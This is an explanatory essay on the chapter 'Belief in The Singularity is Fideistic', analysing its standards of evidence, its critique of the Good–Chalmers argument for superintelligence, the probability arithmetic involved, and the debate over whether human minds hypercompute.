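# Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello's argument that belief in the Singularity rests on faith

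## The chapter, its authors and the argument it attacks

The Singularity is the hypothetical future arrival of machines vastly more intelligent than human beings. On the usual account, people build a machine about as intelligent as themselves, that machine designs a better one, and further improvement depends less and less on people. Forecasters have often put the event only a few decades away. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello challenge this confidence in "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", a chapter in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. They argue that those who expect the Singularity have neither proof nor perception to support them, and so are fideists, people who believe on faith.

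The thesis is about people's grounds for believing in the Singularity, and Bringsjord and colleagues state plainly that it does not imply that the Singularity will never happen. They have friends who hold religious beliefs without good evidence, and they do not infer that those beliefs are false. Whether or not superhuman machines arrive in 2060, say, the outcome would neither refute nor confirm the thesis. A good enough reason for expecting such machines would refute it, and progress in AI matters to the thesis only so far as it supplies such a reason. Bringsjord and colleagues do mean the label "fideist" as a criticism, since they doubt that anyone should take fideists seriously in science and engineering.

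*Singularity Hypotheses* has an introduction and nineteen chapters, the last six of which form a part titled "Skepticism". Several of the sceptics there argue about trends. The futurist Theodore Modis holds that technologies grow along S-shaped curves and level off, and Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti think the pace of change is already slowing. Bringsjord and his co-authors take no position on these trends. The editors printed short replies after seventeen of the nineteen chapters, and this chapter is one of the four that have two.

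Selmer Bringsjord worked in computer science, cognitive science and management at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. Alexander Bringsjord worked at Motalen, a company in the same city, and Bello at the US Office of Naval Research. Vernor Vinge and Michael Anissimov responded to the chapter. Vinge was a science fiction writer. According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983 and brought it into wider use with a 1993 article. Anissimov wrote about futurism and worked for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit.

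In 2011 Bringsjord and Bringsjord, without Bello, wrote an earlier and angrier version of the argument in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an abstract for the planned chapter. They applied their scheme to things "weighty and unseen"; the published chapter adds "temporally removed" and shortens the whole to "wutr". In the abstract they counted the fact that a sharp toddler converses better than any computer as evidence against the Singularity. The chapter uses the comparison only to show that nothing we perceive supports the expectation of human-level machines. The abstract concludes that the belief deserves no serious attention unless one welcomes it as "a religious view of the lowest order", while the chapter ends with the remark about friends.

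The larger change is that the chapter sets out an argument for the Singularity premise by premise, so readers can check the refutation, whereas in the abstract the authors only promise to demolish the arguments for it. But their verdict on believers in general now depends on whether that argument is the best believers have. The authors call it the dominant basis for the belief, which is probably fair for philosophers but less clearly fair for readers of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose case rests on extrapolating the growth of computing power.

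### From Good's explosion to argument A

The argument the chapter attacks goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

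Chalmers fills in the steps, with H standing for the most intelligent machine that people can design. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no more intelligent than H. But it is better at design than people are, so it can produce a machine more intelligent than H, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it produces, and to the next. If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows. The argument does not depend on faster chips. Chalmers treats a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and so speed up their own design work, as a separate idea.

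Chalmers distinguishes three levels in the formal version of the argument. AI is machine intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Bringsjord and colleagues use the same symbols but define them more loosely (at the human level, above it, and far above it), and they add HI for human intelligence. The table shows their argument, which they label A, beside the one they adapted.

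| Step | A, in Bringsjord and colleagues | The original, in Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | There will be AI (created by HI). | There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters). |
| P2 | If there is AI, there will be AI+ (created by AI). | If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters). |
| P3 | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (created by AI+). | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters). |
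| Conclusion | There will be AI++ (= S will occur). | There will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters). |

P1 and P2 together imply AI+, and AI+ and P3 together imply AI++. Bringsjord and his co-authors accept that A is formally valid, so any objection has to be to its premises.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello misplace Good's contribution. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, which is P3 in argument A, but they read Chalmers as using it to defend P2, the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers first presents the step Good supports as the second premise of a shorter, two-premise argument. P2 needs its own defence, and at this stage Chalmers offers only the idea that computer technology keeps advancing, so a human-level machine would soon have a successor above that level.

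The phrase "absent defeaters" is a more important difference. For Chalmers, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prohibit the research. He avoids defining it as anything that would prevent a Singularity, because that would make the conclusion close to trivial. The phrase makes each premise easier to accept. Someone who expects a catastrophe this century might well reject P1 in A but readily accept Chalmers's version. By dropping the phrase, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello gave the believer a stronger claim to defend than Chalmers's own. Their objections to P1 do not rely on this difference. They concern what machines can do, and the main one is that human minds may compute functions that no ordinary computer can.

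Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and each "soon after" means within decades. For Bringsjord and colleagues, the Singularity is the arrival on Earth of computing machines vastly more intelligent than human persons, and S is the proposition that this will happen in the near future, by which they mean in less than a century. Counting from 2012, S is true only if the machines arrive before 2112. A footnote sets aside other hopes that people attach to the Singularity, such as human life without a biological body.

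Argument A contains no dates, yet its last line equates "There will be AI++" with the occurrence of S. If AI arrives in 2150, AI+ in 2170 and AI++ in 2200, then every premise of A is true and so is the conclusion that there will be AI++, but S is false. A is therefore a valid argument that superintelligence will arrive at some time, but not that S will occur.

The slip does little harm to Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello's argument. To reach S, a believer has to put dates into the premises, and a dated premise can never be more probable than the same premise without its date. If "there will be AI" is not probable, neither is "there will be AI by 2080". But the slip makes it unclear whom they are attacking. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and argued for superintelligence only on a scale of centuries. The authors notice this longer horizon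 and reject it as too wide to count as a foreseeable future. They therefore took the believers' main argument from a philosopher who had not asserted the belief they attack.

Other people had asserted it, or something close to it. To show that a century is a generous allowance, Bringsjord and colleagues list four forecasts: Good, by 2000; Vinge, between 2005 and 2030; the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021; Kurzweil, 2030. They present all four as dates for S, but the forecasts are less uniform than that. The list comes from Chalmers, who gives Kurzweil's 2030 as the date for human-level AI. The volume's editors put Kurzweil's date for the Singularity itself at about 2045. Yudkowsky had already disowned the 2021 estimate when Chalmers wrote. Good had hedged his forecast. *All quotes from Irving John Good*, on organism.earth, reproduces a passage in which he calls an ultraintelligent machine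 within the twentieth century "more probable than not". A believer who hedges like this makes a weaker claim than one who names a year, and should need weaker evidence for it.

### Logicist AI and the standard of proof

The authors' idea of a good reason owes much to the kind of AI that Selmer Bringsjord practises. Logicist AI represents knowledge as formulas in a formal logic and treats intelligent thought as inference over those formulas. Suppose a program is to know something about ferries. A programmer might give it three formulas:

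1. ∀x ((Ferry(x) ∧ CarriesCars(x)) → HasRamp(x))
2. Ferry(Aurora)
3. CarriesCars(Aurora)

The formulas are written in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some" applied to individual things. The first formula means that any ferry that carries cars has a ramp. The other two state that the Aurora is a ferry and that it carries cars. The program puts "Aurora" for x in the first formula, combines the second and third to satisfy the condition before the arrow, and derives HasRamp(Aurora), which it had not been told. Anyone can check the derivation line by line, and if the three formulas are true, the conclusion must be true. A neural network, by contrast, would learn from many examples of ferries and store what it learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of reasons.

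The publications of the RAIR Lab, Bringsjord's research group at Rensselaer, show how far the commitment goes. They include "Computer Science as Immaterial Formal Logic" and "Toward Axiomatizing Consciousness", which Bello co-wrote. Good, by contrast, thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

This background explains why Bringsjord and colleagues ask believers for deductive arguments, and why the standard they prefer for such beliefs is an outright proof from certain premises. Few forecasters in any field could meet that standard. The background also explains why they address people who can reason at the level of first-order logic, and assure the reader that "you no doubt are one of them". In a footnote they grant that, according to psychological experiments, most people fail to reason at that level. The scheme is therefore a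 standard for an idealised thinker, as they admit, and a poor description of how people form beliefs about the future.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello's choice of test also reflects their logicism. As evidence that machines remain far from the human level, they point to automatic programming from a formal specification. A person gives the machine a mathematical definition of a function on the natural numbers, such as "f(n) is the number of divisors of n", and the machine has to return a program that computes it. For a logicist this test is close to ideal, because both the problem and the standard for solving it are exact. Researchers with other interests choose different tests. Elsewhere in the volume, Aaron Sloman, who is interested in animal and human intelligence, asks for a robot that can build a toy crane from Meccano parts after seeing a picture of one.

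The three authors state this preference most openly in "Hollow Hope for the Omega Point", their commentary on a chapter by the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber suggested that history's great breakthroughs come at ever shorter intervals and converge around 2040. They answer that faster hardware does not supply the right programs, that prizes for handwriting recognition have no bearing on language or consciousness, and that Schmidhuber picked the breakthroughs to fit the pattern. They write that "Humans aren't numerical; humans are propositional", and name IBM's question-answering system Watson as the best AI achievement of the new millennium.

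### A neighbouring charge of faith

In the chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* just before this one, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, also finds faith among the futurists. Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and others expect that people will one day survive death as software running on a computer, and Proudfoot compares their promises with those of older religions. In this comparison, the program takes the place of the soul, and future machines that reconstruct the dead take the place of God. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes of a posthuman bliss that no living person can imagine, as the twelfth-century rabbi Maimonides did of the world to come.

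Proudfoot also objects on philosophical grounds. If a person is a pattern of information, and a machine makes two copies of the pattern, each copy is that person. The two copies must then be one and the same person, although they are in different places and may lead different lives.

None of this applies to S, which is about machines more intelligent than people, not uploading. The two charges also differ in kind. Proudfoot mostly compares what futurists hope for with what religions promise, while Bringsjord and his co-authors ask what evidence supports a belief, whatever its content, and explicitly say they are not calling the Singularity supernatural. The editors blur this difference in their introduction by citing both chapters for the view that the Singularity is a religious notion.

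The chapters are most similar on Kurzweil, who concedes that a copy of his mind made during his lifetime would not be him, yet keeps the theory that implies it would be. Proudfoot calls this believing what one perceives to be false, which is a complaint about the grounds for his belief. Elsewhere, Proudfoot's comparison does not apply to a believer who expects superhuman machines but no afterlife. Bringsjord and his co-authors would still ask that believer for an account of the evidence.

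## Proof, perception and faith as grounds for belief

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello classify the Singularity as a "wutr" event, meaning one that is weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if it would lead rational people to change their beliefs and behaviour significantly, and unseen if it involves beings that are so far invisible. It is temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Examples of temporally removed events are Hitler's death and the collapse of much of California into the Pacific after some future earthquake.

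Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello admit that these last two descriptions are not rigorous, and rely on examples from Christianity, such as the Resurrection and the virgin birth. These events would matter enormously if they happened, and nobody now living saw them. An isolated breach of physical law in a remote part of the universe would not count as a miracle, because it would lack that importance. The Singularity resembles these events in structure, not in supernatural origin. Vastly superhuman machines would change almost everything, nobody has seen one, and nobody expects one tomorrow. However, a past event may have had witnesses and a future event cannot have had any, which is a problem for the scheme.

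### Chisholm's scale and the three standards

The authors grade evidence on the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's nine-level scale, which runs from certainly false to certain. The table gives the midpoint and the four levels above it, with examples based on those in the chapter.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1; "I exist" |
| Evident | There is a cup in front of me, which I see while healthy and sober |
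| Beyond reasonable doubt | Jones is guilty of murder, on evidence good enough to convict |
| Probable | Jones is guilty, on evidence that favours guilt but is too weak to convict |
| Counterbalanced | A proposition that a rational person would bet neither for nor against |

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello then define three views about what a person needs before believing a wutr proposition. Rationalism requires a deductive argument in which every inference is formally valid and every premise is at least probable. Strong rationalism requires premises that are certain, moderate rationalism premises that are evident, and weak rationalism premises that are probable. Empiricism requires direct sense perception of the being or event by someone whose brain and senses work normally, though the believer may draw valid deductions from what they perceive. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe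 the proposition despite having little or no evidence for it, so that every argument for it has at least one premise rated counterbalanced or lower.

Fideism also has grades, from the "bravest" fideists, who believe contradictions, to the "most timid", who rely on an argument with a merely counterbalanced premise. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello call even the timid kind wishful thinking, on the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. They state this principle for inferences but also apply it to premises.

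Bringsjord and his co-authors are themselves strong rationalists. They anticipate the question of whether any premise is certain, and reply that whatever follows from 1 = 1 is certain, including "1 = 1 or Q" for any proposition Q. Substituting S for Q gives "1 = 1 or the Singularity will occur", which is certain only because of its first half and so gives no reason to expect the Singularity. Truths of logic, even with "I exist" added, seem unable to establish any particular future event. Belief in S is therefore not unusual in failing the strong standard, and the case against the believer has to rest on the weaker grades.

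### Two test cases

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello recommend trying the scheme on the Christian miracles. They classify some arguments for the Resurrection as rationalist, citing the eighteenth-century theologian William Paley, and others as empiricist, citing the contemporary scholar Gary Habermas, but neither label fits well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* describes deductive arguments for miracles as relatively rare in serious modern discussion. Paley's case can be put deductively: miracles are credible if their professed witnesses suffered for their testimony and changed their lives because of it; the central Christian miracles have such witnesses; so they are credible. But Paley did not put it that way himself. Habermas argues that a resurrection explains certain historical facts better than any alternative, including that Jesus died by crucifixion and that his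 disciples later reported experiences they took to be appearances of him. This inference to the best explanation is not formally valid, and it does not rest on perceiving the Resurrection. Read literally, the definitions would make Habermas a fideist, although he argues from evidence throughout.

He fits the scheme if he adds the premise "the best explanation of these facts is true" and defends it as probable. Almost any argument from evidence can become a valid deduction this way, so weak rationalism is much broader than it first appears. The dispute is then over whether the added premise is probable.

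A scientific forecast gives a cleaner test. Suppose astronomers calculate that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in sixty years. The impact is weighty, temporally removed and, unlike the asteroid itself, unseen. Empiricism rules the belief out, because nobody can perceive an impact that has not happened. Strong rationalism rules it out too, since measurements contain errors and the law of gravitation is not a truth of logic. Moderate rationalism probably does the same, because nobody perceives a general law in the way they perceive a cup. Only weak rationalism allows the belief, because the premises about the orbit, gravitation and the absence of any disturbance are each at least probable and together imply the impact.

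So the lowest grade of rationalism is the only fair standard for belief in S, though it is still demanding. The astronomers have a well-tested law that connects the asteroid's present position to the future impact, and a believer in S needs something similar. Kurzweil offers a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace from his work on computer hardware to a claim about the whole history of the universe. According to this law, each technology levels off, but successive technologies build on one another, so overall progress stays exponential. Kurzweil's critics dispute whether that pattern will continue, so a believer in S cannot rely on it as the astronomers rely on gravitation.

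### The argument by elimination

In the chapter's main argument, Bringsjord and colleagues find that argument A meets neither the rationalist nor the empiricist standard. They conclude that the believer is a fideist. They infer this by disjunctive syllogism, the rule that if one of several options must hold and all but one fail, the remaining one holds.

If the empiricist option requires perceiving the event itself, no belief about the distant future can qualify, however good the evidence. That rules out the asteroid forecast as well as belief in the Singularity, so half of the elimination is trivial. This does not ruin the argument, because the rationalist option remains. When Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello discuss perception, they also ask a better question, whether anything we perceive gives us reason to expect human-level machines, and a believer could answer it with evidence.

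A larger problem is that the definition of fideism concerns every argument for the proposition, yet the chapter examines only one. Fisher and Severini recount that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, which suggested human-level machines by about the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini doubt that the surveys were independent of Singularity thinking. They note that one had a response rate of 31 per cent, and that about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the polls. These doubts are reasonable, but they concern a different argument and do not follow from any flaw in A. The chapter supports the narrower conclusion that people who believe in S because of A lack adequate grounds, along with a challenge to everyone else to produce a better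 argument.

The third difficulty is the most serious one for the chapter's title. Fideism, as the authors define it, is a view about how one ought to believe, and someone who wrongly thinks the evidence for S is strong does not hold that view. Good and Chalmers offered premises and invited criticism of them, as rationalists do, so if their premises are weak, they are mistaken rationalists. The authors infer that believers accept the third standard because their grounds fail the first two, but that failure does not show which standard believers accept. The chapter's conclusion suggests that the authors call anyone who believes without adequate grounds a "fideist", since they apply the word to their religious friends on that basis alone. In that sense the charge might still be true, but it would mean only that the belief lacks adequate support.

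### Who counts as a fideist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* describes fideism as an account of how far faith and reason each extend, and warns against using the word as a synonym for religious belief. It quotes the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who defines a fideist as someone who urges reliance on faith rather than reason in philosophical and religious matters. Hardly anyone who argues for the Singularity urges people to rely on faith in this way.

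The history of the word "fideism" partly explains the confusion. Carroll (2008), in *The traditions of fideism*, traces it to nineteenth-century French theology. The Protestant theologians Eugène Ménégoz and Auguste Sabatier applied it to their own position, while Catholic writers came to use it as a reproach. Carroll collects conflicting definitions and concludes that the word helps only when writers make clear which tradition of use they follow. Bringsjord and his co-authors define it, which many writers do not, but they also rely on its bad reputation when they doubt that fideists deserve a hearing in science and engineering.

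Their examples are less secure than they suggest. They name Kierkegaard as the representative of fideism and list Pascal, with Descartes, Leibniz and Paley, among the believers who found it irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on fideism, the four philosophers most commonly associated with it are Pascal, Kierkegaard, William James and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and argued in his wager that belief is still the better bet because the possible reward is infinite. The chapter's own footnote on the weakest-link principle mentions the wager as a case of fideism "forced" by decision theory, so the chapter associates Pascal with both fideism and its rejection.

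The entry also gives reasons to doubt that the label fits Pascal or Kierkegaard. Pascal used reason to show the limits of reason, and his wager is itself an argument. Kierkegaard held that faith goes beyond what reason can grasp, but he distinguished this from believing nonsense, which he thought the understanding would prevent. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello present him as recommending belief in outright contradictions. This reading is contested, and it makes him an extreme comparison for people who forecast the progress of computers.

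### When every premise is probable

Weak rationalism is the fairest of the authors' standards, but it has a mathematical flaw. Suppose that P1 has a probability of 0.7, that P2 has a probability of 0.7 given AI, and that P3 has a probability of 0.7 given AI+. Every premise is probable and the argument is valid, so a person who believes S on this basis satisfies weak rationalism. Yet the probability that all three steps succeed is

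0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.

The remaining probability covers the three ways the sequence can stop. AI may never arrive (0.3), it may arrive but never lead to AI+ (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), or AI+ may arrive but never lead to AI++ (0.49 × 0.3 = 0.147). These add up to 0.657, so a rational person would bet against superintelligence if this were the only route to it.

The weakest-link principle gives the wrong result here because doubts accumulate from step to step. The weakest premise has a probability of 0.7, so under the principle the whole argument would count as probable. With three equally probable premises, each needs a probability of about 0.8 for the conclusion's probability to be just above one-half, and about 0.98 for it to reach 0.95. This helps Bringsjord and his co-authors more than they noticed, because a believer could persuade them that every premise of A is probable and still have no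 good reason to believe the conclusion.

But 0.34 is only the probability of reaching AI++ by this route. Plantinga used similar arithmetic against the historical case for Christianity, giving each of a series of steps a probability of around 0.8 or 0.9 and arriving at about 0.35. Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, replied that such a product is a minimum, because the conclusion may be true even if one of the steps is false. The same holds for superintelligence, because Argument A specifies that AI creates AI+, but people might build AI+ themselves. If other routes have a 0.2 chance of reaching AI++ when this one fails, the total rises from 0.34 to about 0.47.

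Swinburne also points out that long arguments can have very probable conclusions. If 90 widgets taken at random from a batch of 100 are all red, he suggests a probability of 0.9 that the whole batch is red, even though this requires the other ten to be red too. Each step is nearly certain, so little probability is lost. The length of A therefore doesn't count against it by itself, and the believer has to defend particular probabilities.

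Pieces of evidence can also support a conclusion more strongly together than any one of them does alone, which the weakest-link principle does not allow for. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on miracles sets out the calculation for witnesses. Suppose the odds against an event are 100 to 1, and three independent witnesses report it, each ten times as likely to do so if it happened as if it did not. The odds become 10 to 1 in favour (1/100 × 10 × 10 × 10), although no single report would have made the event probable. The witnesses must be independent, which is often hard to establish. Signs of progress in AI would also have to be independent, and many of them have common causes.

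### Vinge's defence of scenarios and of some faith

In his printed reply, Vinge agrees that pure rationalism cannot settle whether the Singularity will occur, and adds that it is of little use outside mathematics. He says that science at its best combines reasoning with observations and experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible, but that technology forecasts can rarely be tested this way. He therefore thinks planners should consider several scenarios and watch for risks, symptoms and benchmarks that would show which one is coming true.

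This method is sensible and doesn't require belief in S, just as a city can prepare for a flood it thinks unlikely. But it supports only the claim that superhuman machines are plausible enough to plan for, and Vinge had made stronger claims elsewhere. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1983 he asserted that the Singularity was inevitable and dismissed the process that would bring it about as "not important". That position is much closer than argument A to what the chapter attacks. By 2012 he was more careful, and expected automation to take over more and more human abilities unless technological surprises or disasters such as nuclear war prevented it.

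Vinge concedes that "some of the players may be somewhat fideistic," and adds, "That's fine." He argues that without some faith among entrepreneurs, there would be fewer failures, but many wonderful innovations would come later or not at all. He does not consider such faith a reason to dismiss the people who hold it, and he does not attribute it to everyone who expects the Singularity.

His defence resembles one that William James gave for religious belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on fideism, James pointed out that a person who waits for proof of other people's goodwill may never make a friend, because trust helps create friendship. An engineer's confidence can similarly help produce the machine. This gives builders a reason to be confident, but it gives a bystander no evidence about whether or when they will succeed. An investor who knows that most founders are overconfident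 has no reason to rate their chances higher just because overconfidence is useful.

### The burden of argument

Fisher and Severini draw on history and politics to make a charge similar to the chapter's. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Fisher and Severini think a transformationalist has to show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows a fairly constant pattern over the long term, and that technology will continue to improve exponentially. The strongest version also requires certainty on all these points, which they think takes "a sort of faith in technology".

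This is fair to those who call the Singularity inevitable, but too demanding of others. Argument A does not require endless exponential progress, since progress could level off far above the human level. Someone who says only that superhuman machines are likely needs evidence of likelihood. Fisher and Severini themselves treat the weak version this way when they allow that such arguments are difficult but not impossible.

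Sceptics who make forecasts also need evidence for them. Fisher and Severini report that Modis, the defender of S-shaped curves, once fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent; in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. Strong sceptics, who hold that nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead, avoid that kind of error because they make no forecast. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello did not need to make one either, since their thesis requires only the claim that believers lack good evidence. But they also write that it looks "highly unlikely" that human intelligence will produce AI, which is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

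## Will machines reach human-level intelligence?

Argument A depends on P1, the premise that there will be AI, and Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello direct most of their criticism at this premise. They work down Chisholm's scale, denying that P1 is certain, beyond reasonable doubt, evident or even probable. They use the theory of computation to argue against the higher levels, and what machines could and could not do in 2012 to argue against the lower ones.

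### Why P1 is not certain

To show that P1 is not certain, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello describe a consistent scenario in which it is false. In this scenario, human minds are more powerful than Turing machines, but AI and the process by which people create it are not. They say that AI can then never reach the human level, and they leave the proof to "motivated readers". The simplest version uses the halting problem.

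A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite program to read and write symbols on an endless tape. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program is not enough to tell, because one that is still going after a billion steps may stop at the next.

No Turing machine can solve this problem. Suppose a program H could, outputting "yes" if program p halts on input x and "no" if it doesn't. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "yes" and halts if H outputs "no". Whichever H outputs, it is wrong about whether D halts when given its own text, so H cannot exist.

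Hypercomputation means computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. The chapter's example is the infinite-time Turing machine, which Hamkins and Lewis (2000), in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, define as an ordinary Turing machine that can keep running after infinitely many steps. After those steps, the machine reaches a "limit" stage, where its head returns to the first cell of the tape and it enters a special limit state. A cell whose value had settled at 0 or 1 keeps that value, and a cell that had kept switching becomes 1.

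Such a machine solves the ordinary halting problem easily. It simulates p on x and writes "yes" if the simulation halts. If it reaches the limit state instead, the simulation has gone through every finite step without halting, so it writes "no". Hamkins and Lewis prove that these machines can also decide the truth of any statement of arithmetic. They study what is mathematically possible and do not suggest that anyone could build such a machine.

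The proof that the chapter omits is now short:

1. People can compute whatever an infinite-time Turing machine can (supposition).
2. People can therefore decide the halting problem.
3. No AI can compute more than a Turing machine can (supposition).
4. No AI can therefore decide the halting problem.
5. A machine at the human level can compute whatever people can, so no AI is at the human level.

The supposition about how people create AI is unnecessary here, since line 3 already covers every AI, however people make it. The argument depends heavily on line 5, but a machine might reach Chalmers's threshold for AI, the intelligence of an average human, without matching every mathematical power a person has.

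On the stricter reading of "human level", the proof succeeds. P1 is false in a consistent scenario, so it is not a theorem of logic or set theory. But almost no belief about the future is such a theorem, including "A shop in Troy will sell bread tomorrow". The proof also didn't need infinite machines, since a scenario with a nuclear war would have shown that P1 is uncertain. And a proposition that isn't a theorem is not always uncertain. "I exist" is not a theorem of set theory either, yet Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello count it as certain.

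### Reasonable doubt and the power of the mind

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello claim that the same reasoning shows that P1, P2 and P3 are not beyond reasonable doubt. That reasoning is not enough by itself, because a jury does not acquit just because the defendant's innocence is logically consistent; it needs some reason to take innocence seriously. Bringsjord et al. therefore add that the mind may have more than Turing-level power, since no one has shown otherwise. Their argument then depends on whether this is a serious possibility.

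The extension to P2 and P3 fails in any case. Both are conditionals, and in first-order logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The scenario where AI never reaches the human level therefore counts only against P1, since it makes both P2 ("if there is AI, there will be AI+") and P3 ("if there is AI+, there will be AI++") true.

The chapter refers readers to earlier work for evidence about the mind, chiefly *Superminds* (2003), in which Bringsjord and Zenzen hold that people process information at, below and above the level of Turing machines. Selmer Bringsjord gave a two-page version of the case in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (2009). He begins with functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. Turing machines can compute only a tiny part of them, so if the mind is a Turing machine, it cannot compute the overwhelming majority. His evidence is that mathematicians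 reason about the functions no Turing machine can compute, and have developed a theory of machines that could compute them.

But reasoning about a function is different from computing it. Hamkins and Lewis proved their theorems about infinite computations in a finite number of lines, and an ordinary computer can check a finite proof once someone has written it out formally. Bringsjord anticipates the reply that AI researchers will find a way to express such mathematics in a form suited to Turing machines, but he gives no argument that they can't.

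Bringsjord and Arkoudas make the first of two longer, more ambitious arguments in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004). A sceptical reviewer reduced it to three steps: no Turing machine can possibly solve the halting problem; a person could possibly solve it, since we can imagine someone performing infinitely many steps in a finite time; so people have greater computational ability than Turing machines. The second step concerns what an imaginary person could do. We can just as easily imagine a computer that performs infinitely many steps, as Hamkins and Lewis describe, but nobody concludes from this that real computers can hypercompute.

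The other argument uses the "busy beaver" function, Σ. Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s left on the tape by any Turing machine that has n internal states, starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. No single Turing machine can compute Σ(n) for every n. *Hyperminds*, a survey of arguments that the mind is more than a computer, sets out the reasoning of Bringsjord and his colleagues. They suppose that every person is a Turing machine below some fixed level of complexity. From some n onwards, machines that simple cannot determine Σ(n). But people have determined the first six values, and anyone who can determine Σ(n) can determine Σ(n + 1). By induction, people can determine every value, which contradicts the supposition.

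The step from n to n + 1 comes close to assuming the conclusion, because no Turing machine can determine every value of the busy beaver function. The six known values barely support this step, since a Turing machine can store six numbers in a table. According to *Hyperminds*, sceptics complained that the premise implies that people will eventually solve any problem, and Bringsjord's group replied that even infinite-time machines cannot solve some problems. This reply limits the premise but gives no reason to believe it. In the abstract of *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006), the group describes the argument as "formidable, not conclusive".

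The best-known critic of hypercomputation is the logician Martin Davis, who argued in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that hypercomputers produce uncomputable outputs only because their designers allow them uncomputable inputs, such as numbers with infinitely many exact digits. This objection applies less well to infinite-time machines, which need endless steps instead. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2012) defended hypercomputation against Davis in *The Myth of 'the Myth of Hypercomputation'*. Nayebi (2012) objects more broadly, in *Practical Intractability*, that the models proposed so far cannot be built under accepted physics. There is some dispute about this, since Hamkins and Lewis cite work in general relativity in which one observer computes forever and another receives the result after a finite time, though nothing suggests that a brain contains such an arrangement.

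Davis thinks there is every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms, but that we don't know whether they do anything else. He adds that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favours the view that they don't.

### Anissimov and Chalmers on minds beyond Turing machines

In his printed reply, Anissimov also appeals to Ockham's razor and to decades of evidence from cognitive science. He asks on what basis Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello claim that people are more powerful than Turing machines. In the passage he quotes, they only suppose this to show that P1 is not certain, and even a wildly implausible supposition would serve that purpose.

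Anissimov's question is a good one when applied one step further down the scale, where Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello need some evidence that minds might exceed Turing machines. The chapter gives only references. Selmer Bringsjord also believes outright that minds do exceed them. In *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, he and Sundar G. mention "the mind's ability to effortlessly hypercompute" as an established fact. So although Anissimov misreads the passage, he correctly identifies what its lead author believes.

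Anissimov's positive argument is weaker. He combines the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything an algorithm can, with the assumption that intelligence consists of "fuzzy algorithms", and concludes that Turing machines can be intelligent. Someone who believes in hypercomputing minds rejects that assumption, and the only support left for it is its popularity among cognitive scientists, which is some evidence. He also suspects that his opponents start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards, and he may be right, but that would not make their arguments bad.

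Selmer Bringsjord gives a fuller version of the argument in a companion paper. He aims mainly at the later steps to superintelligence, but he also argues that people have powers beyond those of Turing machines and that AI cannot have them. One of Chalmers's two objections in *The Singularity: A Reply* is that there is little reason to think people have such powers, because the arguments from Gödel's theorem that Bringsjord has used elsewhere fail.

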